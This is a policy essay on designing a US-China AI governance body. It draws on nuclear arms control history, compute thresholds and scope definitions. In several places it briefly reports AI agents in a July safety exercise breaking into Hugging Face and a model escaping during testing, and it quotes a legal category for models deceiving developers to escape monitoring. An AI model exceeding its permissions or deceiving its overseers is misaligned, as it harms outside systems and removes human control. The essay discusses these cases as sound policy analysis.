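| Point | Nuclear non-proliferation | US-China competition over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts restraint | States without the weapon | The two leaders themselves |
| What the parties trade | Renunciation in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament | Restraint or information in return for the same from the rival |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and training compute, which indicate capability only roughly |
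| Civilian use | Reactor fuel differs physically from bomb material | One model can serve civilian and military users |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most frontier models |
| Copying | Each new bomb needs more material | A copy of a model needs only storage |
| Speed of change | The amount needed for a bomb is stable | The compute needed for a given capability falls |

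The row on restraint matters most for designing an institution. States that have renounced nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, while the five nuclear-weapon states accept them only through voluntary offers. The IAEA plans for the possibility that one of the five will remove material from safeguards without telling it. The United States and China are both among the five, so neither has ever been under the compulsory inspections that people usually have in mind when they propose an IAEA for AI.

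The trade would also be different. A country without nuclear weapons could agree not to build them in exchange for reactors, which it wanted for other reasons. China already has its own frontier developers, and the United States can't offer it access to AI in return for doing without AI. Each power's main offer is the same restraint it asks of the other, although the United States could also offer China chips.

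Regulators can set a threshold in training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, and count the chips capable of reaching it, but compute is a less reliable thing to count than plutonium. A significant quantity of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, stays at about 8 kg from decade to decade because it depends on physics. The compute that a given AI capability requires falls as training methods improve. If it halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 2.5 × 10^25 two years later, well under the threshold. A regulator that kept its threshold fixed would miss that model, and one that kept lowering the threshold would have to inspect more and more companies.

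Banning an AI capability is unattractive when it also has civilian uses. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could promise reactors to everyone because reactor fuel needs months of further work before it can go into a bomb. But an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair them or an intruder exploit them, depending on the user's instructions and permissions. An inspector cannot see those by examining the chips.

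In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that a body like the IAEA would suit AI poorly, partly because of private ownership. Companies, start-ups and universities drive AI, whereas a few governments dominate the nuclear sector. The IAEA already inspects privately owned power stations through agreements with their governments, which weakens this argument. But a president could order the armed forces to comply with a limit on warheads, and would probably need a domestic law to make OpenAI or Google comply with a limit on training. The companies could lobby against that law or challenge it in court.

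Nabil also thinks AI has much lower barriers to entry, because data, algorithms and expertise are easier to obtain than bomb material. This is true of most AI but not of frontier training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) estimates that a leading training run cost $10 million to $100 million at the time, and expects it to cost tens of billions within a decade if the trend continues. He concludes that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

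That concentration lasts only until someone copies the trained model. The IAEA mainly detects theft by checking a plant's accounts for missing material, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so this method would not detect it. A frontier model takes months to train, which gives inspectors about as much time to detect a violation as they have with low-enriched uranium. But once training ends, anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model almost at once.

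Nabil's strongest argument is that rival governments generally accept that the spread of nuclear weapons harms international security, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. India and Russia opposed even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and China abstained. Belfield answers that testing can supply the missing evidence by showing how much a particular model would help someone planning a cyber or biological attack. The September agreement on an incident channel suggests that the United States and China can begin by agreeing on something much narrower.

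### How two rivals handled their own limits

The NPT left limits on the superpowers' own arsenals to later negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limited offensive missiles. These were arms control agreements, in which the two powers limited their own weapons, and any limit on American and Chinese frontier models would have the same structure.

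No outside agency inspected the two countries. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, each monitored the other through "national technical means", such as its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal their activities from it.

The American and Soviet governments created a Standing Consultative Commission to address questions that might arise from satellite pictures but needed other information to answer. Its founding document, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972), is only a few paragraphs long. Each side appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it needed. The commission was to meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. The memorandum did not provide for a neutral chair, votes or penalties.

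The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes the commission's first priority as procedures for destroying, dismantling or replacing weapons under the 1972 agreements. The commission finished these procedures in three sessions, and the two governments signed them in July 1974. Later it dealt with changes to the location of missile defences, carried out the five-year review of the ABM Treaty and worked out faster notifications under a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. By September 1979 it had completed 15 sessions.

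Its charter also allowed either government to raise "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about strange conduct without first accusing the other of a violation. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* explains that American intelligence analysts looked for signs of non-compliance, a working group of the National Security Council made recommendations, and the president decided whether to raise the matter in Geneva. Once a question was raised, the other government could offer information voluntarily.

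One example is the commission's handling of air-defence radars. The ABM Treaty restricted the testing of defences against long-range missiles, but both countries had ordinary air defences at their missile test ranges. If an air-defence radar was on during a missile test, the other side couldn't tell whether it was doing its usual job or being secretly tested against missiles. The commission addressed the problem in 1978 and went further in June 1985, when the two sides agreed not to launch long-range missiles towards such a range, or interceptors from it, while its air defences were operating. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that the agreement came out of a two-month session.

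The new rule removed the cause of suspicion, so neither government had to confess to anything. The United States and China could use the same approach for AI agents by agreeing, for example, that developers will test agents' hacking skills only on computers with no internet connection. If an agent being tested then broke into a foreign network, its developer would have broken the rule, and the two governments could establish this without first agreeing on anyone's intentions.

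The commission kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had made the exchanges more candid and contributed substantially to the results (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979). He also acknowledged that privacy conflicted with the American preference for openness. The administration compromised by informing selected congressional committees of any specific understandings. An AI commission would need a similar arrangement, and perhaps one for companies, since their engineers would have to explain many of the incidents.

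The commission could do little about a serious breach, such as the radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards, because radars in the interior could support a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced across 4,600 km of Soviet territory, according to the American negotiating instructions of 1988 in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*. The Soviet side said the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American officials replied that the angle of its antenna suited watching the horizon, where missiles would appear.

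The dispute over the Soviet radar began in 1983 and reached the two countries' leaders. By 1988, the United States wanted the Soviet Union to demolish the radar's buildings and blow up their foundations. It also told its delegates to that year's treaty review to avoid technical discussions, and considered a second session of the commission that year unnecessary. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar violated the treaty, and there was later a plan to turn it into a furniture factory.

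Politics was part of the reason for the failure. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating further limited what it could do. *SALT Shakers*, a press commentary in the CIA's files, argued that the commission could have closed the legal loophole around the radar in a better political climate. That is possible, although the 1985 agreement on air defences came in the middle of the dispute. The commission could still settle a technical ambiguity that neither government had much reason to preserve, but it could not make the Soviet Union give up an expensive installation.

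The United States and China could copy the commission's membership, its privacy and the right to ask about ambiguous conduct without first negotiating any limits. But without a treaty defining permitted conduct, an inquiry might produce an explanation but could not produce a finding of compliance. Each country would also find it harder to see what the other was doing. A satellite could photograph the radar at Krasnoyarsk, whereas a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing. Other verification methods might fill part of that gap, but most need the other side's cooperation.

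### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that both are hard to make and necessary for the most dangerous work. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips overall, so controls could leave ordinary electronics alone. Many steps in the production of AI chips also depend on a single company, whereas each of the goods with both civilian and nuclear uses on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

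This would make a registry practical. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from six firms: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chips are also harder to stockpile than plutonium, because each generation soon becomes outdated. A country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind the frontier even if it kept its old ones.

Two developments weaken the comparison. Each advance by Huawei reduces the number of chips that an American-led registry would record. Belfield considered Chinese self-sufficiency years if not decades away, but he wrote in 2024. The American restrictions of 16 November 2026 point to another difficulty. A registry can record that a chip is in Malaysia without recording that a company in China is renting it, so inspectors would need to track customers as well as hardware.

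The history of the NPT is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that two rivals can agree to keep a capability from others well before they agree to limit it themselves. The United States presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own the following month. They disagreed sharply over American plans to share control of nuclear weapons with NATO allies, which the Soviets saw as a way of giving West Germany access to the bomb. They still settled on a common text by 1968, while both were adding to their arsenals.

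Such an agreement between the United States and China might cover the models most useful for making biological weapons or attacking power grids, but it would not limit the race between the two countries' developers.

### An "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI"

Belfield's paper, published online in July 2025, is one of the more detailed attempts to adapt nuclear institutions to AI. He describes four institutions that would reinforce one another. Governments would regulate large training runs at home. An International AI Agency would align their rules and monitor compliance, following the example of the IAEA, a model OpenAI has also used. A Secure Chips Agreement would do for chips what the NPT does for nuclear exports. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would build frontier models together.

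The agency would set safety standards, monitor the companies and data centres that train frontier models, and help more countries share the benefits. Belfield would begin with cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The agency would later check whether companies had published the safety documents they promised, then monitor computing remotely, and finally try inspecting data centres. He points out that the IAEA also grew slowly, and agreed on its standard inspection agreement about 13 years after it was founded.

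Belfield sees an advantage in including China, because members would worry less about rivals undercutting their standards if all the main frontier developers belonged to one body. But he expects three obstacles: general antagonism between the United States and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

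Without China, such an agency could improve testing in the allied countries but do little about the rivalry, because it could not explain Chinese incidents or monitor Chinese laboratories. If China joined, the agency could compare how both countries test their models, and its monitors could one day check an agreed limit, though someone would still have to negotiate that limit. Belfield's agency is meant to promote frontier AI and make it safer, so both powers could pass every inspection while racing as fast as before.

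The Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries to join. Members would not export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. A country that later complied could buy them again. The plan needs only a few producers to participate actively, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Beijing would probably see this as a more permanent version of the present export controls. Belfield responds that current controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would give it a way to regain access. That gives a designer something better to offer China. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, if access to chips raised China's payoff from mutual restraint from 2 to 3, the chance of detection needed for China to comply would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

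But the same chips would shrink the American lead. If this lowered America's value for mutual restraint from 3 to 2, its threshold would rise from 1/3 to 2/3, and the problem would move from China to the United States. China would also have to believe the offer, and a president who says he could accept selling it no chips is in a poor position to promise it the best ones in return for inspections.

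The joint allied project offers the least on this point. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help fund. He rules out including China because of the risk of theft, and calls a joint American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. But he argues that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, because allies would be hard to recruit for a surprise attack and it would be hard to hide a large training run in a project with many partners.

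But the project is also meant to give the allies a clear lead. Belfield believes this would leave them more time for safety, and that may be true for their own developers. If the Chinese government saw its main competitors pool their money and chips, it would have reason to speed up, and reports about what the project was training might confirm its fears.

Belfield also mentions a possible fifth institution, "a new START for AI", named after the series of nuclear treaties that includes New START, but leaves its design outside the paper's scope. It would rely on close mutual monitoring designed to protect each side's secrets. Of the five institutions, this one addresses US-China rivalry most directly, because it assumes that both parties have the capability and distrust each other. The agency and the chip agreement could support it with common standards and records of hardware, but they could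 not replace it.

### Would other states see a cartel?

Other countries could see a regime run by two powers as a cartel. The United States and China might describe a restriction as a safety measure while using it to protect their companies from competitors. Belfield accepts a version of this criticism for his chip agreement, which, like the NPT, could appear to divide states unfairly into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He expects large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent limits on their access.

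The NPT gives such states good reasons for suspicion. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty can block an amendment, and all five have kept their weapons despite Article VI. Members originally agreed to the treaty for 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make a later extension depend on progress towards disarmament.

Defenders of an unequal regime can reply that most of the world joined the NPT anyway. By 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force. They gained access to civilian technology and some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs, and many evidently thought this was worth the inequality. A two-power AI regime could similarly offer, for example, access to capable models, computing power and the results of safety tests. The offer would have to be generous, because countries that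 can now download free Chinese models would be giving up that access.

Limits that bind only the two powers are easier to defend. The ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences and imposed no obligations on Brazil or India. An agreement to slow American and Chinese training runs would likewise take nothing from other countries, and it would give their developers a chance to catch up. The suspicion of a cartel applies mainly to rules about what others may buy, build or download. The designers of a bilateral agreement can reduce that suspicion by leaving those rules out and negotiating them with the states they affect.

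This separation might not last. Washington and Moscow could accept limits on themselves partly because no other arsenal came close to theirs. If French or Emirati developers approached the frontier while American and Chinese ones held back, the two powers would want to extend the limits to them. They would need the consent of countries that had taken no part in setting the limits, and would have to offer them something in return, as the drafters of the NPT did in Article IV.

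## How to define what the body covers

Even a limit that binds only the United States and China needs a definition of what it limits. Drafters have to decide which systems, activities, actors and events the rules cover and what they expressly exclude, and the answers depend on what the rules are for. A warning system should cover any AI agent that breaks into computers abroad, however small its model. A limit on training needs a threshold that a developer can check before training starts. No single definition would suit both, so a treaty would work better with a short scope clause for each purpose.

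### Four tests for choosing the systems

Existing laws pick out systems by their training compute, their measured capability, their intended use or the size of their developer.

| Test | Example in law | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP in the EU, more than 10^26 operations in California | Expensive general models from any developer | Efficient models, and skills added cheaply after training |
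| Measured capability | EU: as capable as the most advanced models | Capable models of any size | Skills that nobody tested for or that a developer hid |
| Intended use | EU rules for high-risk systems | Small models in sensitive jobs | Accidents, misuse and models with no fixed purpose |
| Developer's size | California: annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that can afford to comply | State laboratories and young companies |

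Lawmakers like the compute test because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before building it. The test also puts little burden on the industry, since Belfield expects even the leading companies to carry out frontier training runs only once or twice a year. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The developer may then argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California set its higher threshold in SB 53, a September 2025 law archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

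However, compute is only a proxy for danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The EU uses compute mainly as evidence of capability. *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission, wording as of July 2026) also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This test measures danger more directly than compute does, but nobody can apply it until the model exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI skills, become too easy within years or even months. Scores also depend on how testers prompt a model, what software surrounds it and how much compute it uses to answer.

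Capability tests raise two more problems when the parties are rivals. The results would show which country is ahead, and the two powers have no equivalent of the Commission to rule on a disputed model. Each government would have to designate its own models, and the other could only ask questions, as the American and Soviet commissioners did.

The EU first defined what its AI Act covers by intended use. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains that lawmakers built the Act around systems in particular contexts, then added compute thresholds when models such as ChatGPT emerged during the negotiations. A test based on intended use works for a hiring tool or a medical device, but it works badly for AI agents because they can do things nobody intended, as when agents in July's safety exercise broke into Hugging Face. A US-China body could still use the test to exclude harmless products.

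A developer's size is more useful for deciding how much it must do than for deciding whether the rules cover it. In California, every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic information about a new model, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a full safety framework. A military laboratory has no revenue, so a treaty that relied on this test would exempt it. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, instead covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, according to a California Assembly analysis. That test would cover a state laboratory, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on whose prices to use.

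The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model. Reach matters for harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users. But reach is a poor guide for the United States and China, because a model used only inside one laboratory has almost no reach and may be the most dangerous one in the country.

It is probably best to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, and capability to decide which rules then apply to them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) similarly treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that is not enough on its own.

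### What a compute line means in chips and months

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. The chip then completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so the thresholds translate as follows.

| Training compute | Chip-days | One way to do it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California's line) | 2.9 million | 100,000 chips for 29 days |
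| 10^25 FLOP (the EU's line) | 290,000 | 10,000 chips for 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29,000 | 1,000 chips for 29 days |

Few organisations could afford the project in the first row, but many companies and most governments could afford the one in the last. As training methods improve, a model with the same capability takes less compute to train and so moves down the table. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed falls to a tenth after about 2.1 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, it takes about 1.3 years. Training that now takes 100,000 chips could then be done with 1,000 after 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one.

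Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a higher estimate, about sixfold a year, using a scale that combines 38 benchmarks. Its method measures how much capability rises with compute among models that a developer trained in the same way, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. But the data were sufficient for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series. The estimated gain was about fourfold a year for one family and about 20-fold for another.

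| Estimate | Gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, central figure | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 2024 study, 95 per cent interval | 1.8 to 5.3 times | 3.9 to 1.4 years |
| 2025 study, central figure | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 2025 study, full range | 1 to 50 times | Never to 7 months |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a yearly rate is the right measure of algorithmic progress. It attributes most of the gain from 2017 to 2023 to two innovations whose benefit depends on how much compute is used. If that is correct, a rate measured on the largest models may overstate how quickly a developer with few chips can catch up.

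At any of these rates except the lowest, a fixed compute threshold misses more and more models that reach a dangerous capability with little compute. Whatever the rate, it also covers more and more ordinary models, because developers keep using more compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the growth in training compute at four to five times a year. Their forecasts of how many models would have passed 10^25 FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

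One proposal was to raise the EU's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A rising threshold suits shared testing, which aims to examine the newest models. But a threshold that limits what either power may train, or that keeps a capability from terrorists, must fall over time to keep blocking the same capability. A treaty that covers both testing and restrictions therefore needs two thresholds, one that rises and one that falls.

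The text must also include a method for counting the operations used in training. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed, their rate of use and the training time, as in the example above. It can also multiply the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from) and then by six. Erben and colleagues compared the second method with a detailed calculation for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the results differed by about 6 per cent. They prefer the chip method, partly because it reveals less about a developer's techniques, and rivals would have the same reason to choose it. The unit should be "operations", as in California, because a threshold in floating-point operations might not cover a developer that trained with whole-number arithmetic.

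### Four gaps in a compute line

A model can gain much of its skill after pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns from a large body of data. One later method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. California counts the compute used in this later training towards its threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) finds that the EU probably counts both fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data, and that a former American executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

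Counting later training solves only part of the problem. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A model that starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would reach only about 9.1 × 10^25, still under California's threshold, however much its skills improved. Reinforcement learning also needs less communication between chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, which makes it easier to spread over several sites. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mostly improved old models with methods that use so little compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

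A second gap is the compute that a model uses when it runs, which the EU, British and former American thresholds all leave out. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model uses more compute when it runs.

Adding running compute to the total would be awkward because it depends on how many customers use the model and for how long. A treaty could instead require testers to measure a model's capability at the largest amount of running compute its developer uses or sells. Direct controls on running models look less promising between states. Ansari examined 20 such controls and found that commercial technology already existed for 15, but rated none adequate against a capable state that wanted to evade it.

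Distillation creates a third gap, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get much of the larger model's performance at a fraction of the cost. European guidelines address this by adding the larger model's compute to the small model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a blog from the law firm DLA Piper.

That rule would be hard to apply between the United States and China. A Chinese company that distilled an American model through an online service would not know how much compute the original had used. It would also be reluctant to declare the copying, which the American developer might treat as theft. Distilled models are therefore a strong reason to include a capability test, which applies regardless of where a model's skills came from.

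Open-weight release poses a separate problem, because once thousands of people hold a model, there is nobody to bind with rules. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The EU exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A two-power body would have to go further by covering the publication of weights as a separate activity and requiring a check beforehand. It should expressly exclude copies that were already public when the rules began.

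### Which activities the rules cover

Release is the simplest activity to define. California's law describes it as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

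A body that covered models only after release would miss some of the events that worry the two governments most. An unreleased model could escape during a test, as the agents did in July. Both laws address part of this problem. The European Commission's guidelines cover internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The two governments should have warnings cover testing and internal use once a model can act on a computer outside its developer's control.

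Limits have to start earlier, with training. The natural time for a first notice is when a developer commits its chips to a training run, which Erben and colleagues place three to four weeks before training begins. They propose adding a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. A shared testing programme could work with only the report on the final model, and it would be easier to negotiate because advance notice reveals upcoming models to a rival.

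Military use is the hardest activity to include. The EU exempts purely military systems, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on a similar exemption, but they could limit it to how a military uses a model and still cover the model itself. An army could then keep secret how it uses a model in planning, but the training run that produced the model would still count towards a limit, and the model's escape from a military network would still require a warning. If the exemption covered the model too, either government could avoid a limit by moving its largest training run to a defence laboratory.

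### Which actors each government answers for

The parties would be governments, but companies build most of the models, so the treaty must say which companies each government answers for. It could assign companies by headquarters, which would make the United States responsible for OpenAI and China responsible for DeepSeek. But neither government would then answer for a company from a third country that trained in an American data centre. Assigning responsibility by the location of the chips would cover that company, but it would miss a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia, because Malaysia would not be a party. Using both rules would be safer, though the two governments would sometimes report the same run.

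Under the European guidelines, people who modify somebody else's model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that would be almost a million chip-days on the figures above. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model would take far less. The high threshold spares thousands of small European firms these duties, and a US-China body could copy it for training limits. The body should not copy it for warnings, because a modification that uses little compute can turn a published model into a tool for attacks.

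A government can promise to warn the other side about a criminal group on its territory, investigate the group and share what it finds, but it can't promise that the group will obey a treaty. Bessent's mention of cyberattacks by non-state groups suggests that the United States wants the body to cover such cases, so the text should define the government's duty separately from the group's conduct.

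### Which events count

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" was written for a state emergency office, and it shows what a cross-border definition would need to change. It has four categories:

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
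- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An agent that broke into a Chinese bank without injuring anyone or causing vast losses could fit only the category on deception, and lawyers could argue about whether it did. The quiet theft of a model's weights would fit none of the four categories, although it might give a third party a frontier capability.

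The two powers would do better to define an event by what happened than by how many people it hurt. The list could include an AI system that exceeds its permissions and reaches computers in the other country, the theft of a covered model's weights, and an attack by a third party that relies on a covered model. The incident channel's procedure should separately set how serious such an event must be before a government sends a warning.

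### What to leave out

The agreement should state what the body does not cover, because each government can later interpret an omission in its own favour. For these two countries, a sensible list of exclusions would contain export controls and tariffs, rules on political content, military plans, and the weights and source code of commercial models. Ordinary AI products below the agreed thresholds would be exempt from testing and limits, but an accident involving one could still require a warning.

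An exclusion should describe an activity, such as "the use of AI in planning military operations", rather than an institution, such as "the armed forces". It should also state which duties it removes. For example, if the two governments exclude model weights from inspection, they may still want a warning when somebody steals the weights.

### A checklist for any proposal

The following questions apply to a treaty, a bill or a two-page plan. If one goes unanswered in the text, the two governments will have to settle it later, probably during a dispute.

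- Which job does each rule serve?
- What number or test decides whether the rule covers a system, and can a developer apply it before training starts?
- Does the compute count include reinforcement learning, artificial training data and any larger model that the developer copied?
- How much running compute may a model use when testers measure its capability?
- Do the rules apply to training, internal use and the publication of weights, or only to commercial release?
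- Which government answers for a company that trains abroad or on rented chips?
- Would the July break-in at Hugging Face have counted as an event, and would the theft of a model's weights?
- Could a government escape a rule by moving the work to a military laboratory?
- Who can change the definitions, how often, and what applies if they disagree?

### Revising the definitions without reopening the treaty

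The EU's experience shows that the power to revise a threshold does not ensure that it is revised. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law. Out-Law reported in 2025 that the rise of DeepSeek had led EU policymakers to consider doing so. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that nine months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. In July 2026, the threshold in force was still 10^25.

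Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions, but the legislature decides. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they begin training, and that outsiders can check. Those criteria would also suit a treaty.

An automatic rule would avoid such delays. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. They warn that developers could not plan around it, and that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to move it. The second problem would be worse between two rivals, because the country with the largest run would in effect set the threshold for both.

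A workable procedure could combine a timetable, a veto and a default. The periods and rates below are illustrative.

1. The treaty states the purpose of each line, and an annex contains the numbers, tests and counting rules. Revisions can change the annex but not the parties, their duties or the exclusions.
2. Technical experts from both countries meet every six months, the interval Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU. They review how many models each line catches, whether any model below it has reached a covered capability, and what new evidence shows about efficiency.
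3. A change they agree on takes effect after 60 days unless either government objects in writing and gives reasons.
4. If the governments disagree, a formula in the annex applies until they settle the matter. A line meant to hold capability constant might fall by a factor of three each year, from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 and then to 1.1 × 10^25.
5. Either government can call an extra session at short notice, for instance after a sudden gain in efficiency.
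6. A training run that has already begun stays under the old numbers unless both governments agree that the danger is immediate. Runs typically last two to six months, so this exception would not delay a change for long.

The default in step 4 matters most, because without it the government that benefits from an outdated line could keep it by objecting to every change. But a falling line would most affect developers who rely on efficient training with few chips. Many of them are Chinese, so China might ask for a slower rate or for something in return. The uncertainty about efficiency is another reason to start with a modest rate and let the experts correct it.

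Both countries would need domestic laws that refer to the annex instead of repeating its numbers. Otherwise, each revision might not take effect in the United States until Congress amended a statute, and the American and Chinese thresholds could differ for months.

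## Why proposals leave their scope open

Few proposals for an international AI body would satisfy that checklist. Most describe who should meet and what they should discuss, but not which systems, activities and events the rules would cover. OpenAI has proposed several versions of such a body since 2023, each with a different scope.

### OpenAI's US-led body with China as a member

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a US-led global AI governance body with China as a member. He argued that the United States could use its lead to create a global mechanism to make AI systems safer and more resilient. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report of the briefing.

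He said the body could resemble the IAEA. One way to set it up would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the AI safety institutes other countries were creating. OpenAI had already suggested this link in Washington. The White House did not immediately comment, but its officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

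Bloomberg's account does not give a threshold for which models the body would cover, list its activities or describe any powers over laboratories. Lehane compares the body to both the IAEA and a network of safety institutes, but the IAEA sends inspectors under legal agreements, while a network of institutes would mainly compare test methods. A Chinese official could not tell from this account whether DeepSeek would have to admit inspectors or only exchange papers with CAISI.

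Journalists soon supplied missing details. The next day, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) listed safety benchmarks, information sharing and coordination on high-risk deployments among the body's reported tasks. Later that month, The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026) described China as a "co-equal stakeholder". Bloomberg's article does not mention that status and describes a body that the United States would lead.

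OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, was more exact. It also proposed something like the IAEA, but only for projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. A section headed "What's not in scope" excluded models below the threshold. The proposal also left each country to decide what an AI may say. But it gave no figure for the threshold, so developers still could not have known whether the rules applied to them.

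The summer 2026 versions put less weight on inspection. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June, favours compatible national safety frameworks, trusted channels for findings about risk and coordinated responses to incidents. In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give countries and companies that follow the rules access to the technology. Two weeks later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) tied the plan to "democratic values" and wrote of equipping "the good guys". That language suits a group of democracies better than a body that includes China.

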